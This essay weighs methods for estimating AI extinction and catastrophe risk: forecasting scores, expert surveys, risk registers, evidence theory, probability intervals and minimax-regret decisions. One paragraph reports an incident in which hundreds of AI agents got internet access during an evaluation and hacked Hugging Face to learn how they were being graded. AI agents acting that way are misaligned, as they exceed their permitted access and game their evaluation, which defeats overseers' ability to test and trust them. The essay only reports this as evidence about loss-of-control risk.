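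Those totals apply only if the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores on the ordinary events are identical and cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events rarer than 1%. The second forecaster would expect ten of the thousand to happen, and about five would. An insurer with many rare events on its books could run such a test, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of error undetectable. Their conclusion does hold for AI extinction, because nobody has a thousand comparable cases.

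Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that existing estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives a 1% chance to an event loses 0.01 points if it does not happen, while one who gives it a one-in-a-million chance loses 13.8 points if it does. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster does best to report the higher end of the plausible range.

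Strictly, as they say in a footnote, the rule rewards reporting the average. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.01% and 10% should report about 5%. That is close to the top of the range, but it is the right input for a cost-benefit calculation, like the 2.6% in the earlier example of the $10 million safeguard. It misleads only readers who take it for the forecaster's typical view.

### Why the estimates vary so much

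*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, starts from a survey in which AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction within five years. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The first of the eight reasons is that every such estimate includes some made-up figures. Made-up figures can still be useful. For example, most people do not know the population of Tanzania, but they know it is between ten thousand and a billion, so even a poor guess has a limited error. Another reason is that a probability has no such lower limit, so an estimate of extinction risk can be wrong by any factor.

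Even a large dataset can fail to give a reliable probability of extinction. titotal gives the example of terrorism, for which researchers have compiled data on more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. The number of deaths per attack follows a power law, a regular pattern in which larger attacks are steadily rarer. If the pattern continued up to the whole human population, the chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years would be 3 in a billion. titotal does not trust this figure, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation adds seven more. The power law's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven orders of magnitude, that difference alone changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion.

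Some of the variation comes from how people ask the question. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, it gave respondents examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number that comes to mind. This is the best evidence on the list because it comes from a direct comparison. However, the follow-up changed both the format and the examples, and the respondents were not experts.

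Trying to be modest can also make an estimate far too high. Scientific estimates imply about a 1 in 14,000 chance of a major eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years, but someone who knows nothing about it may think it overconfident to go below 5%. Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can make an estimate too low. In 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver counted six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, which comes to about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver probably overlooked how much success at one stage made success at the next more likely. Forecasters are also prone to ordinary biases, such as assuming that the future will resemble the present, and groupthink, in which people cluster around the first prominent estimate.

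These reasons explain why the estimates vary, but not that they are too high overall. Modesty raises an estimate, while long chains of steps and an expectation of normality lower it. titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them, which is a weaker claim than that the risk is small.

### Private belief and public justification

Many people reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that if nobody can estimate the chance of extinction, nobody can say that it is low. This is correct as a point about what to believe, and it weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims, that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. That claim depends on their view of how the technology will develop. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes several parts of that view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the idea that advanced AI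 will spread slowly through the economy.

But the reply does not address their main argument. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Advocates of a restriction therefore carry the burden of proof, and if they lack evidence, the freedom stays, whatever the true risk. For the same reason, they decline to discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk. Leaving this out is consistent if the question is who must justify a law, but it would be a serious omission in an estimate of the risk.

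A critic who wants to answer the argument from public justification has to dispute the burden of proof. Releasing a dangerous model imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they could reasonably reject a rule that lets developers go ahead until somebody proves the danger. British nuclear regulators do not wait for such proof. On this view, a developer that calls its model safe enough owes the public the same kind of explanation as a government that calls it too dangerous. The objection removes the presumption in the developer's favour, but it does not show that the risk is high.

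Advocates of numbers also reply that a government that refuses to assign a probability still has to decide. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This approach supports better emergency planning, but it does not settle whether to adopt a policy that is justified only if the risk is substantial, such as requiring a licence to train the largest models. A government that rejects this requirement either believes the risk is too low for the benefits to outweigh the costs or thinks nobody has justified the restriction. The advocates' reply shows that officials who weigh costs and benefits cannot avoid holding some private belief about the odds, but it does not give them a justification to offer a company that objects to the licence.

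*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, adds that a policy's effects are also uncertain, including whether it would raise or lower the risk. The safeguard in the earlier example was certain to work, but the value of a real policy depends on how much it changes the chance of a catastrophe. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. If the true reduction were one in a million, the figure would be about 8,000. If the policy were equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount, the average benefit would be zero, however large the potential loss.

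This is a better answer to large expected losses than their comparison with Pascal's wager. The wager says that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward in heaven should outweigh everything else, whereas an estimate of 3% is not tiny and the loss of eight billion lives is finite. Gowers is also arguing that mathematicians should work on AI safety, which restricts nobody, so he does not need the public justification that a ban would require.

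A third reply is that stated probabilities make people accountable. People who disagree about extinction usually also disagree about nearer events, which can be checked. Suppose one group of forecasters gives a 60% chance to a serious loss-of-control incident within two years, and another gives 5%. An observer who trusted both groups equally should put 92% of that trust in the first group if the incident happens, and only 30% if it does not. This does address public justification, because anyone can look up the result. But it tests only the near-term forecasts. A group could be right about every incident and still wrong about whether such incidents lead to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects.

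Expert surveys are weaker evidence for policy than they may look. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Because most of the respondents were academics, the survey is good evidence against the theory Alexander is disputing, that AI companies invented the danger to raise their share prices. But it only shows what researchers believe. Whether a regulator can cite it as a reason for a law depends on what the researchers based their answers on, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor would have policymakers ignore averages of such estimates.

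The demand for evidence already has political support. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and called for risk management "rooted in science and fact". A year later, he signed Senate Bill 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor favour a similar approach, since they count transparency among the measures that help whichever view of AI turns out to be right.

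In their later *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they set a higher bar for rules that act on anticipated harm, burden people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypass the normal legislative process. They treat export controls on chips as a modest step and acknowledge that limits on access to advanced models might help in the short run. The test of direct responsibility applies to rules on misuse, where a criminal does the harm with a company's product. It gives developers little protection against rules on loss of control, because there the developer's own system does the harm.

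Such cases have now occurred. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. A record of such incidents could support estimates of how often similar ones will occur. Using that record to estimate the probability of extinction would raise the same difficulty as using titotal's terrorism data, with far fewer cases to start from.

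### Blame and reassurance

Narayanan and Kapoor leave companies free to use whatever forecasts they like. The case against using weak numbers inside an organisation comes from a different literature, which studies what risk management does for the people who practise it. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that professionals who face blame when things go wrong begin to manage the risk to themselves. They prefer procedures that leave a record, such as checklists, sign-offs and disclaimers, because an inquiry will check whether they followed the procedure. Giving a frank judgement becomes dangerous for them, even though uncertain problems call for more frankness.

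An analyst who writes "we do not know" in the ransomware entry of an AI developer's risk register invites criticism, and one who writes "5 of 5" obliges a manager to act or explain why not. A rating of "3 of 5" with a documented method could protect both the analyst and the manager, because if an attack follows, the firm can show that it had identified the risk and reviewed it on schedule.

Blame can also lead people to avoid numbers, since vague words are harder to prove wrong. Power's theory is therefore an objection to all defensive record-keeping. He proposed giving professionals more freedom to state honest judgements without being punished if those judgements turn out to be wrong.

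In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans to deal with disasters that no organisation could handle. An operator that admitted it could not clean up a huge oil spill might lose its permission to ship oil, so it writes a plan. The plan reassures regulators, the public and often the planners. The oil industry had a plan for recovering a very large spill in Alaska before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989, but crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

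In Clarke's view, the planners treated something unknown as a larger version of something familiar, and were not usually lying. American civil-defence officials, for example, drew on experience with hurricanes and floods when they planned to evacuate whole cities before a nuclear attack. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about reference classes applies to these comparisons too. An organisation can use a comparison to meet a requirement to have a plan, even if the comparison would not survive scrutiny as evidence.

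Both theories are easier to illustrate than to test, because a careful process and a defensive one produce similar paperwork. Clarke also chose cases in which the plans had little chance of working. He did not consider plans for ordinary fires and small spills, which draw on long experience, to be fantasies. His argument therefore applies more strongly to an AI developer's plan for regaining control of an escaped system than to its plan for banning criminals' accounts.

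### How a weak estimate gains authority

A guess can end up looking like a finding even when everyone acts in good faith. The table shows what happens to the hypothetical ransomware estimate as it moves through the firm.

| Document | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Analyst's notes | "Perhaps 2% to 40%. The number of criminal groups is a guess, and two of the five experts would not give a figure." |
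| Risk register | Likelihood 3 of 5, "possible" (10–30%) |
| Summary for the risk committee | Amber, stable |
| Board paper | "All misuse risks are within the limits that the board has approved" |
| Register a year later | 3 of 5, "no change since last review" |

The register has one box for likelihood, so the analyst picks the category that covers the middle of the range and leaves the doubts in the notes. The committee has dozens of risks to get through in an hour, so it sees only a colour. Several managers then approve the rating before it reaches the board. Each of them checks only that the entry is complete, but a director may well assume that somebody checked the estimate. A year later the analyst has left, and the successor starts from the existing score of 3, which the board has already approved.

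Repetition can also make an estimate look better supported than it is. titotal imagines a respected thinker who puts the chance of some catastrophe at 5%. Others keep their own estimates close to that figure, and 5% soon becomes the moderate consensus. Suppose each expert's estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten. The average of five independent estimates would typically be wrong by a factor of about three, but if four of the experts copied the first, the average would still typically be wrong by a factor of ten. A reader who sees only five similar numbers cannot tell whether the experts reached them independently.

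On 9 September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon wrote on X that he had left Anthropic because he feared human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention in the days that followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (The News International, 2026) reported this as a personal estimate in the body of the article, but the line under the headline called it "Anthropic's admission", presenting one employee's judgement as a company's finding.

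In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title will take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. The figure did make Hubinger's belief clear and give critics something definite to dispute, which is a real advantage over saying "I am very worried." But no available evidence could settle that dispute, and stating a number did not make the belief any better founded.

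Numbers may also lose their meaning before they reach decision-makers. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. In their account, experts turn vague fears into precise figures, and policymakers turn the figures back into vague fears. Verbal ratings are no less prone to this problem, and a board learns less from "medium" in a risk register than from "10–30%".

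Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their process and evidence along with each figure. A firm could similarly record whether each rating is based on past cases, a tested model or judgement alone, and keep that label with the rating in every report up to the board. Directors would then see that a "3 of 5" for ransomware is based partly on records of real attacks, while the same score for loss of control is almost entirely opinion.

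## The case for separating ignorance from chance

A director who sees a rating labelled "judgement alone" can tell that little evidence supports it, but nobody can calculate with a label. Some risk analysts would keep the calculations and represent ignorance with a separate number. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, argues for doing this with AI in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). Lohn objects to the habit of asking experts for "p(doom)", a single probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The objection is mainly about unprecedented risks. Lohn accepts that ordinary probability often works for cyberattacks, which are common enough for analysts to collect statistics.

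### Belief and plausibility

Lohn's main example is a six-sided die. An observer has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. There are three reasonable answers to the question of whether the next roll will show a star:

- Only one face definitely has a star, so the evidence for a star has a weight of 1/6. Lohn calls this the belief.
- Two faces definitely have no star, which leaves four that might. The plausibility of a star is 4/6.
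- One in three of the visible faces has a star. If the hidden faces are similar, the probability of a star is 1/3.

The roll is random, but the observer also doesn't know what is on the hidden faces, and the gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures that ignorance. If the observer turned the die over and found exactly one more star, belief, plausibility and probability would all be 2/6. The estimate of 1/3 also depends on an assumption about the hidden faces, which 1/6 and 4/6 do not require. An observer who gave each hidden face an even chance of having a star would estimate about 42% instead.

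These definitions come from evidence theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book. Its central idea is that evidence can support a set of outcomes without favouring any one of them. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) gives the example of a system failure with three possible causes. An expert gives component A a 0.3 chance of being the cause and knows nothing about B and C. A conventional analyst might split the remaining 0.7 equally, which gives B a probability of 0.35, a more exact figure than the expert's knowledge justifies. In evidence theory, the 0.7 stays on the set "B or C", so B has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.7.

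Formally, let m(S) be the weight of evidence on a set of outcomes S, with all the weights adding up to 1. For any claim A,

Bel(A) = total of m(S) over every S that lies wholly inside A

Pl(A) = total of m(S) over every S that overlaps A = 1 − Bel(not A)

Belief in a claim and belief in its opposite need not add up to 1. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury has a belief of 0.8 in his guilt but a belief of 0 in his innocence, because an unreliable witness might still have named the right man.

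### Confidence triplets

Lohn represents an expert's view of an AI catastrophe as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1. Belief in the catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is C + I. Lohn leaves out ignorance when calculating the probability, C / (C + N), so two very different triplets can give the same probability.

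| Triplet | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

An expert with the first triplet has all the relevant evidence, so the only remaining uncertainty is due to chance. A policymaker who trusts this expert has no reason to pay for more research and should ask what it would cost to reduce a one-in-four risk. With the second triplet, the same 25% is based on almost no evidence for or against. New findings could change that estimate to almost any value, so it may be better to fund research first.

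However, whether the two probabilities match depends on Lohn's formula. If the analyst divided the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the second triplet would give about 50%. The formula is also very sensitive to small changes when C and N are tiny. Raising C from 0.001 to 0.002 lifts the probability from 25% to 40%, and few experts could say whether they meant 0.001 or 0.002. The example shows that one probability can stand for different states of knowledge, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 25% from someone who knows almost nothing.

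Triplets might also show what a disagreement is about. In one forecasting study, a sceptical group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Lohn points out that the triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would produce those figures, respectively. The groups would then agree on the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they do not know. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants for triplets. Their stated reasons suggest that their beliefs differed too. The concerned group cited cases of more intelligent species driving others extinct, while the sceptics expected sweeping changes to come slowly.

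Lohn therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Without those answers, an analyst has to guess what an expert's "20%" means. It could mean [0.2, 0.8, 0], from someone who claims to know everything relevant, or [0.2, 0, 0.8], from someone with some evidence for catastrophe and none against. An analyst who considers the expert only 30% reliable can multiply C and N by 0.3 and assign the rest to ignorance, which turns [0.2, 0.8, 0] into [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

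### Combining two experts

Dempster's rule combines evidence from independent sources. Suppose one expert's triplet is [0.2, 0, 0.8] and another's is [0, 0.5, 0.5]. The analyst multiplies each weight from the first expert by each weight from the second. When one weight represents evidence and the other represents ignorance, their product counts toward whatever the evidence supports.

| | Second expert: no catastrophe (0.5) | Second expert: ignorance (0.5) |
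|---|---|---|
| **First expert: catastrophe (0.2)** | Conflict: 0.1 | Catastrophe: 0.1 |
| **First expert: ignorance (0.8)** | No catastrophe: 0.4 | Ignorance: 0.4 |

The experts cannot both be right in the conflicting case, so the rule discards that 0.1 and divides the other weights by 0.9 to make them add up to 1 again. The result is about [0.11, 0.44, 0.44]. Belief in catastrophe is 0.11, and its plausibility has fallen from 1, in the first expert's view, to 0.56. In general, with K as the total weight of conflict,

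m(A) = [total of m₁(S) × m₂(T) over all S and T whose overlap is exactly A] / (1 − K)

Lohn discusses two alternatives, Yager's rule and logarithmic pooling. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance instead of discarding it. Logarithmic pooling is for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently. With two equally trusted experts, it multiplies their figures for C and takes the square root, does the same for N and I, and rescales the results. Sentz and Ferson's survey of combination rules also includes simple averaging. The four methods give the following results for the two experts above.

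| Method | Combined triplet | Plausibility of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | [0.11, 0.44, 0.44] | 0.56 |
| Yager's rule | [0.10, 0.40, 0.50] | 0.60 |
| Simple average | [0.10, 0.25, 0.65] | 0.75 |
| Logarithmic pooling | [0, 0, 1] | 1 |

Logarithmic pooling discards all of the experts' evidence, because each expert assigned zero probability where the other had evidence. It works much better in Lohn's own example, where [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] combine to about [0.05, 0.25, 0.70].

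How the analyst interprets what an expert leaves unstated matters more than the choice of method. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the remainder is ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 0.32, since both experts have some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the remainder is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the combined belief is only 0.04. The same opening answers can therefore give results that differ by a factor of almost eight, which is a good reason to ask Lohn's extra questions.

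Dempster's rule can also count the same evidence more than once. If five experts independently arrived at [0.2, 0, 0.8], their combined belief would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. But if four of them had adopted the first one's opinion, as in titotal's example of a respected thinker's 5%, it should still be 0.2. Experts on AI risk read the same papers and talk to each other, so analysts can rarely assume independence.

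### Zadeh's objection

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found a more dramatic failure. In Sentz and Ferson's retelling, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales what is left, so the belief in a brain tumour becomes 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

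Ordinary probability does not avoid this result, because Dempster's rule gives the same answer as multiplying and rescaling probabilities when neither source admits any ignorance. Much of the absurdity arises because each doctor gave the other's favourite diagnosis a chance of exactly zero, which nobody should take literally. If the analyst considers each doctor only 99% reliable and assigns the other 1% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion a belief of 0.49 each, and the tumour about 0.015.

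Other remedies change the rule. Yager's version leaves the tumour at 0.0001 and assigns the other 0.9999 to ignorance, which is cautious but discards nearly everything the doctors reported. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistics package, models the case differently and gets the same result as a rule that assumes only that at least one doctor is right. Both put 98% of the weight on "meningitis or concussion", which is what most people would conclude. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (Aragão and Alcântara, 2024) replaces Dempster's rule because that rule can disregard the opinions of equally credible experts.

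Each of these repairs is reasonable, but the analyst has to choose one, and the choice can determine the answer. Lohn acknowledges that having several methods with varied and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. This shortcoming is most serious where experts disagree strongly, as they do about AI catastrophe. A firm that uses any of these rules should at least report the separate triplets next to the combined one.

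### Intervals of probability

An analyst can also express ignorance as a range. In imprecise probability, the analyst gives only a lower and an upper probability. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, explain that an interval of 0.2 to 0.5 means the analyst considers the event at least as likely as drawing one particular ball from an urn of five, and no more likely than drawing one particular ball from an urn of two.

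Intervals are easiest to defend when the experts agree on part of the problem. Suppose they agree that a phishing attack on ten employees succeeds if at least one clicks, and that the employees act independently. They disagree about whether the click rate is 6% or 20%. The chance of success is then between 1 − 0.94¹⁰ and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 46% to 89%. Calculating this interval requires only the two click rates, whereas a Monte Carlo simulation would also require a weight for every rate in between.

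An interval can also reflect disagreement over which method to use. The forum post *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* makes a related argument within Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives. It argues that the available evidence settles the probability of a large asteroid impact whichever reasonable scientific framework an analyst adopts, but not the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. If that is right, a single figure for an unprecedented catastrophe partly reflects the analyst's choice of framework, and a range across frameworks would be more honest.

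Evidence theory cannot express every set of probability intervals, even though belief and plausibility look like the two ends of such an interval. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990) gives an example with three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, where all anyone knows is that none has a probability above one half. Intervals express this as 0 to 0.5 for each outcome. In evidence theory, each pair of outcomes would need a weight of 0.5, because the third outcome is at most 50% likely. The three pairs would then have a total weight of 1.5, but the weights must sum to 1.

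Pearl also shows that Dempster's rule can create false precision. Three prisoners are equally likely to be the guilty one, and a jailer truthfully names prisoner 2 as innocent. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how the jailer would choose. If the jailer names prisoner 2 whenever possible, prisoner 1 has a 1/2 chance of being guilty. If the jailer names prisoner 3 whenever possible, then prisoner 3 must be guilty, and prisoner 1's chance is 0. Prisoner 1's chance of being guilty is therefore somewhere between 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, with no sign that anything is unknown.

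### Strength of knowledge

Terje Aven, a risk analyst at the University of Stavanger and a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, proposes recording ignorance mostly in words. According to ASIS International's *Refining Risk Management* (2011), his work on this began after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed more than 160 people. Aven assessed a similar Norwegian platform, and when he presented the probabilities of various accidents, someone asked what the probabilities meant. He had no satisfactory answer.

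*On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain* (Aven and Renn, 2009) defines risk as "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity, with respect to something that people value. Kaplan and Garrick's definition includes a probability for each scenario. In Aven's, probability is only one way to describe the uncertainty, and a full description also includes the knowledge it is based on. Flage and colleagues write this description as (C′, Q, K), where C′ is the consequences the analyst has specified, Q is a measure of uncertainty such as probability, and K is the background knowledge. Two risks can have the same C′ and Q but a very different K.

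Flage and colleagues rate K by asking about assumptions, data, expert agreement, and understanding of the phenomena. Knowledge is strong only if all four are good, and an analyst may call it weak if even one is bad. The table applies these tests to two entries in the imaginary AI developer's register.

| Test | Ransomware | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Treats the stages of an attack as independent | Depends on how future systems will behave |
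| Data | Many past attacks, but little on AI's part in them | No relevant history |
| Agreement | Two of five experts would not give a figure | Estimates differ by orders of magnitude |
| Understanding | Good for the attack, poor for how defenders will adapt | No accepted model |

Both entries are rated "weak", although the firm clearly knows more about ransomware. If nearly every AI risk gets the same rating, the rating will not help a board decide which estimates to trust. Reporting the four answers separately would preserve the difference. Flage and colleagues also suggest testing each assumption by asking how far it might be wrong and how much that would change the result. For instance, an analyst who assumes that leaking gas ignites at once would recalculate the deaths for a delay of 30 seconds. An AI developer could test the assumptions in its ransomware estimate the same way, including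 the number of criminal groups, to show the board which one most needs checking.

Aven only partly supports the case for evidence theory. Lohn quotes Aven's complaint that some views of risk are "simply misguiding the decision-maker in many cases". Aven (2016), in *Risk assessment and risk management*, gave expected loss as the best example of such a view, and also rejected definitions of risk that use probability alone. But Aven would keep probability as a tool, and thinks that advocates of evidence theory often misunderstand it. On Aven's account, a probability of 0.1 means that the analyst is as unsure of the event as of drawing one particular ball at random from ten. Anyone can give such a figure, however little they know. Readers may assume it rests on more knowledge than it does, but adding a note on the strength of that knowledge is a simpler remedy than adopting new mathematics.

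### Can experts state their own ignorance?

An expert who cannot judge the probability of a catastrophe may be no better at judging the triplet C, N and I. Lohn concedes that both tasks are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities. Lohn suggests that triplets might have an advantage if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of the expert's claims, as it can be with witnesses. Flage and colleagues add that an interval replaces one somewhat arbitrary number with two, and report that assessors need a lot of training to get used to intervals. They recommend keeping exact probabilities in most cases where knowledge is poor, with a description of that knowledge, and adding intervals only where the information naturally comes in that form.

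Statements of ignorance are also harder to check. Someone who answers [0, 0, 1] to every question can never be wrong. A supervisor could test less extreme answers across many events. If an expert gives 100 events a belief of 0.1 and a plausibility of 0.4, roughly 10 to 40 should happen. But the expert can always pass this test by widening the gap between belief and plausibility, and analysts who fear blame have a strong incentive to do so. Lohn replies that the main purpose is to think and communicate clearly about risk, and that accuracy comes second. This is a fair defence of asking the extra questions, which take little effort, but a weaker defence of calculating with the answers.

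There may also be outcomes that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for frontier AI "even the relevant events cannot be fully enumerated", which undermines any method that starts from a fixed list. A triplet for "catastrophe" avoids this problem because a catastrophe either happens or does not, but a more detailed analysis of particular scenarios avoids it only if the analyst leaves some weight on "something else".

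### When the interval is too wide

For the firm with the $10 million safeguard, the break-even chance of a loss was 1%. An interval of 2% to 8% would settle its choice, but an interval of 0.2% to 5% would not. The earlier calculation settled the second case only by giving the two estimates equal weight. An advocate of intervals would rightly say that those weights were invented and that the firm now knows its evidence is insufficient, but the firm still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard.

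Using only the upper end of the range, plausibility, also causes problems, because plausibility is high for almost any claim that nobody has investigated. Lohn expects that high ignorance about AI "may lead to alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". The claim that AI will prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened might also score 0.997, and the same reasoning would then support faster development.

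Belief can mislead a decision-maker too. In Pearl's example, Paul will win $1,000 if Peter correctly guesses whether Mary has made a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will guess by tossing a coin. While Paul does not know the filling, neither heads nor tails guarantees that he will win, so his belief in winning is 0. If he learns the filling, whether it is ham or turkey, one side of the coin guarantees a win, and his belief rises to 1/2. Someone who acted on belief would therefore pay to learn the filling, although the answer could not affect the chance of winning. Lohn cites Pearl's praise for belief functions as a "rich language for describing the evidence", but Pearl added that the available methods for combining evidence could not use this richness in decisions.

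A firm whose interval contains its break-even point can look for more evidence, if it has time and the search is worth the cost. Otherwise it needs a rule for choosing, such as preparing for the worst case, because neither evidence theory nor the interval provides one.

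## The case for plans that hold up across scenarios

Another approach is to choose an action that would turn out tolerably well in many possible futures, without first predicting which will occur. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed a method called robust decision making. They call a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. They designed the method for policies whose effects last for decades, where a plan that is ideal for the expected future may fail badly in another. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still warns that the quest for predictions can be "counterproductive and sometimes dangerous" for problems such as climate change.

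### Minimising regret

Suppose an AI developer can release a new model now, release it with extra safeguards, or delay it for more safety work. The developer considers three scenarios: the model is harmless, criminals misuse it, or it contributes to a severe accident. The table shows invented total costs in millions of dollars.

| Option | Harmless | Misuse | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
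| Release with safeguards | 20 | 40 | 300 |
| Delay | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Regret is the difference between the result of the chosen action and the best result available in the scenario that occurs. In the misuse scenario, releasing with safeguards costs the least, at $40 million. A firm that released the model immediately would pay $100 million, so its regret would be $60 million.

| Option | Harmless | Misuse | Severe | Largest regret |
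|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 60 | 920 | 920 |
| Release with safeguards | 20 | 0 | 220 | 220 |
| Delay | 80 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

The minimax regret rule, which comes from the statistician L. J. Savage, selects the option with the smallest largest regret. If c(a, s) is the cost of action a in scenario s, the rule picks the action that minimises

the largest value, over all s, of [c(a, s) − lowest cost available in s]

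Here the rule selects delay. It counts only losses that a different choice would have prevented, unlike a rule that avoids the highest cost. A scenario that costs $1 billion whatever the firm does adds nothing to any option's regret.

A firm that minimised expected cost would need probabilities and might choose differently. If the chance of misuse is 25%, releasing with safeguards is the cheapest option on average when the chance of the severe scenario is below about 20%. Above that, delay is cheaper. A firm using minimax regret would choose delay even if the chance of the severe scenario were one in a million.

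Adding an option that nobody would take can also change which option the rule selects. Suppose the firm could sell unrestricted copies of the model, which would earn $300 million if the model is harmless and cost $5 billion in the severe scenario. The rule rejects this option because its regret is so high. But the possible $300 million gain raises the regret of every other option in the harmless scenario. The largest regret is now $380 million for delay and $320 million for releasing with safeguards, so the selection switches to releasing with safeguards. Expected cost does not have this defect, since each option's average depends only on its own costs.

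### Best and worst cases in regulation

Government agencies face the same choice between rules. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, criticises the guidance that the US Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies in 2003. It told them to present several scenarios when they could not estimate likelihoods, but it did not explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results. Farber considers planning for the worst case alone a blunt tool, especially when precautions are expensive, and sees more promise in a rule called α-maxmin. For each option, the decision-maker calculates

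α × worst cost + (1 − α) × best cost

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses pessimism. In the example, delay always scores 80, releasing with safeguards scores 20 + 280α, and releasing now scores 1,000α. The firm should release now if α is below about 3%, add safeguards if it is between 3% and 21%, and delay if it is higher.

To apply the rule, a decision-maker must answer three questions: what is the best case worth considering, what is the worst, and how pessimistic should the decision-maker be? Farber likes that politicians and the public can understand these questions. Accountable officials then make the value judgements, which would otherwise be hidden in a technical analysis.

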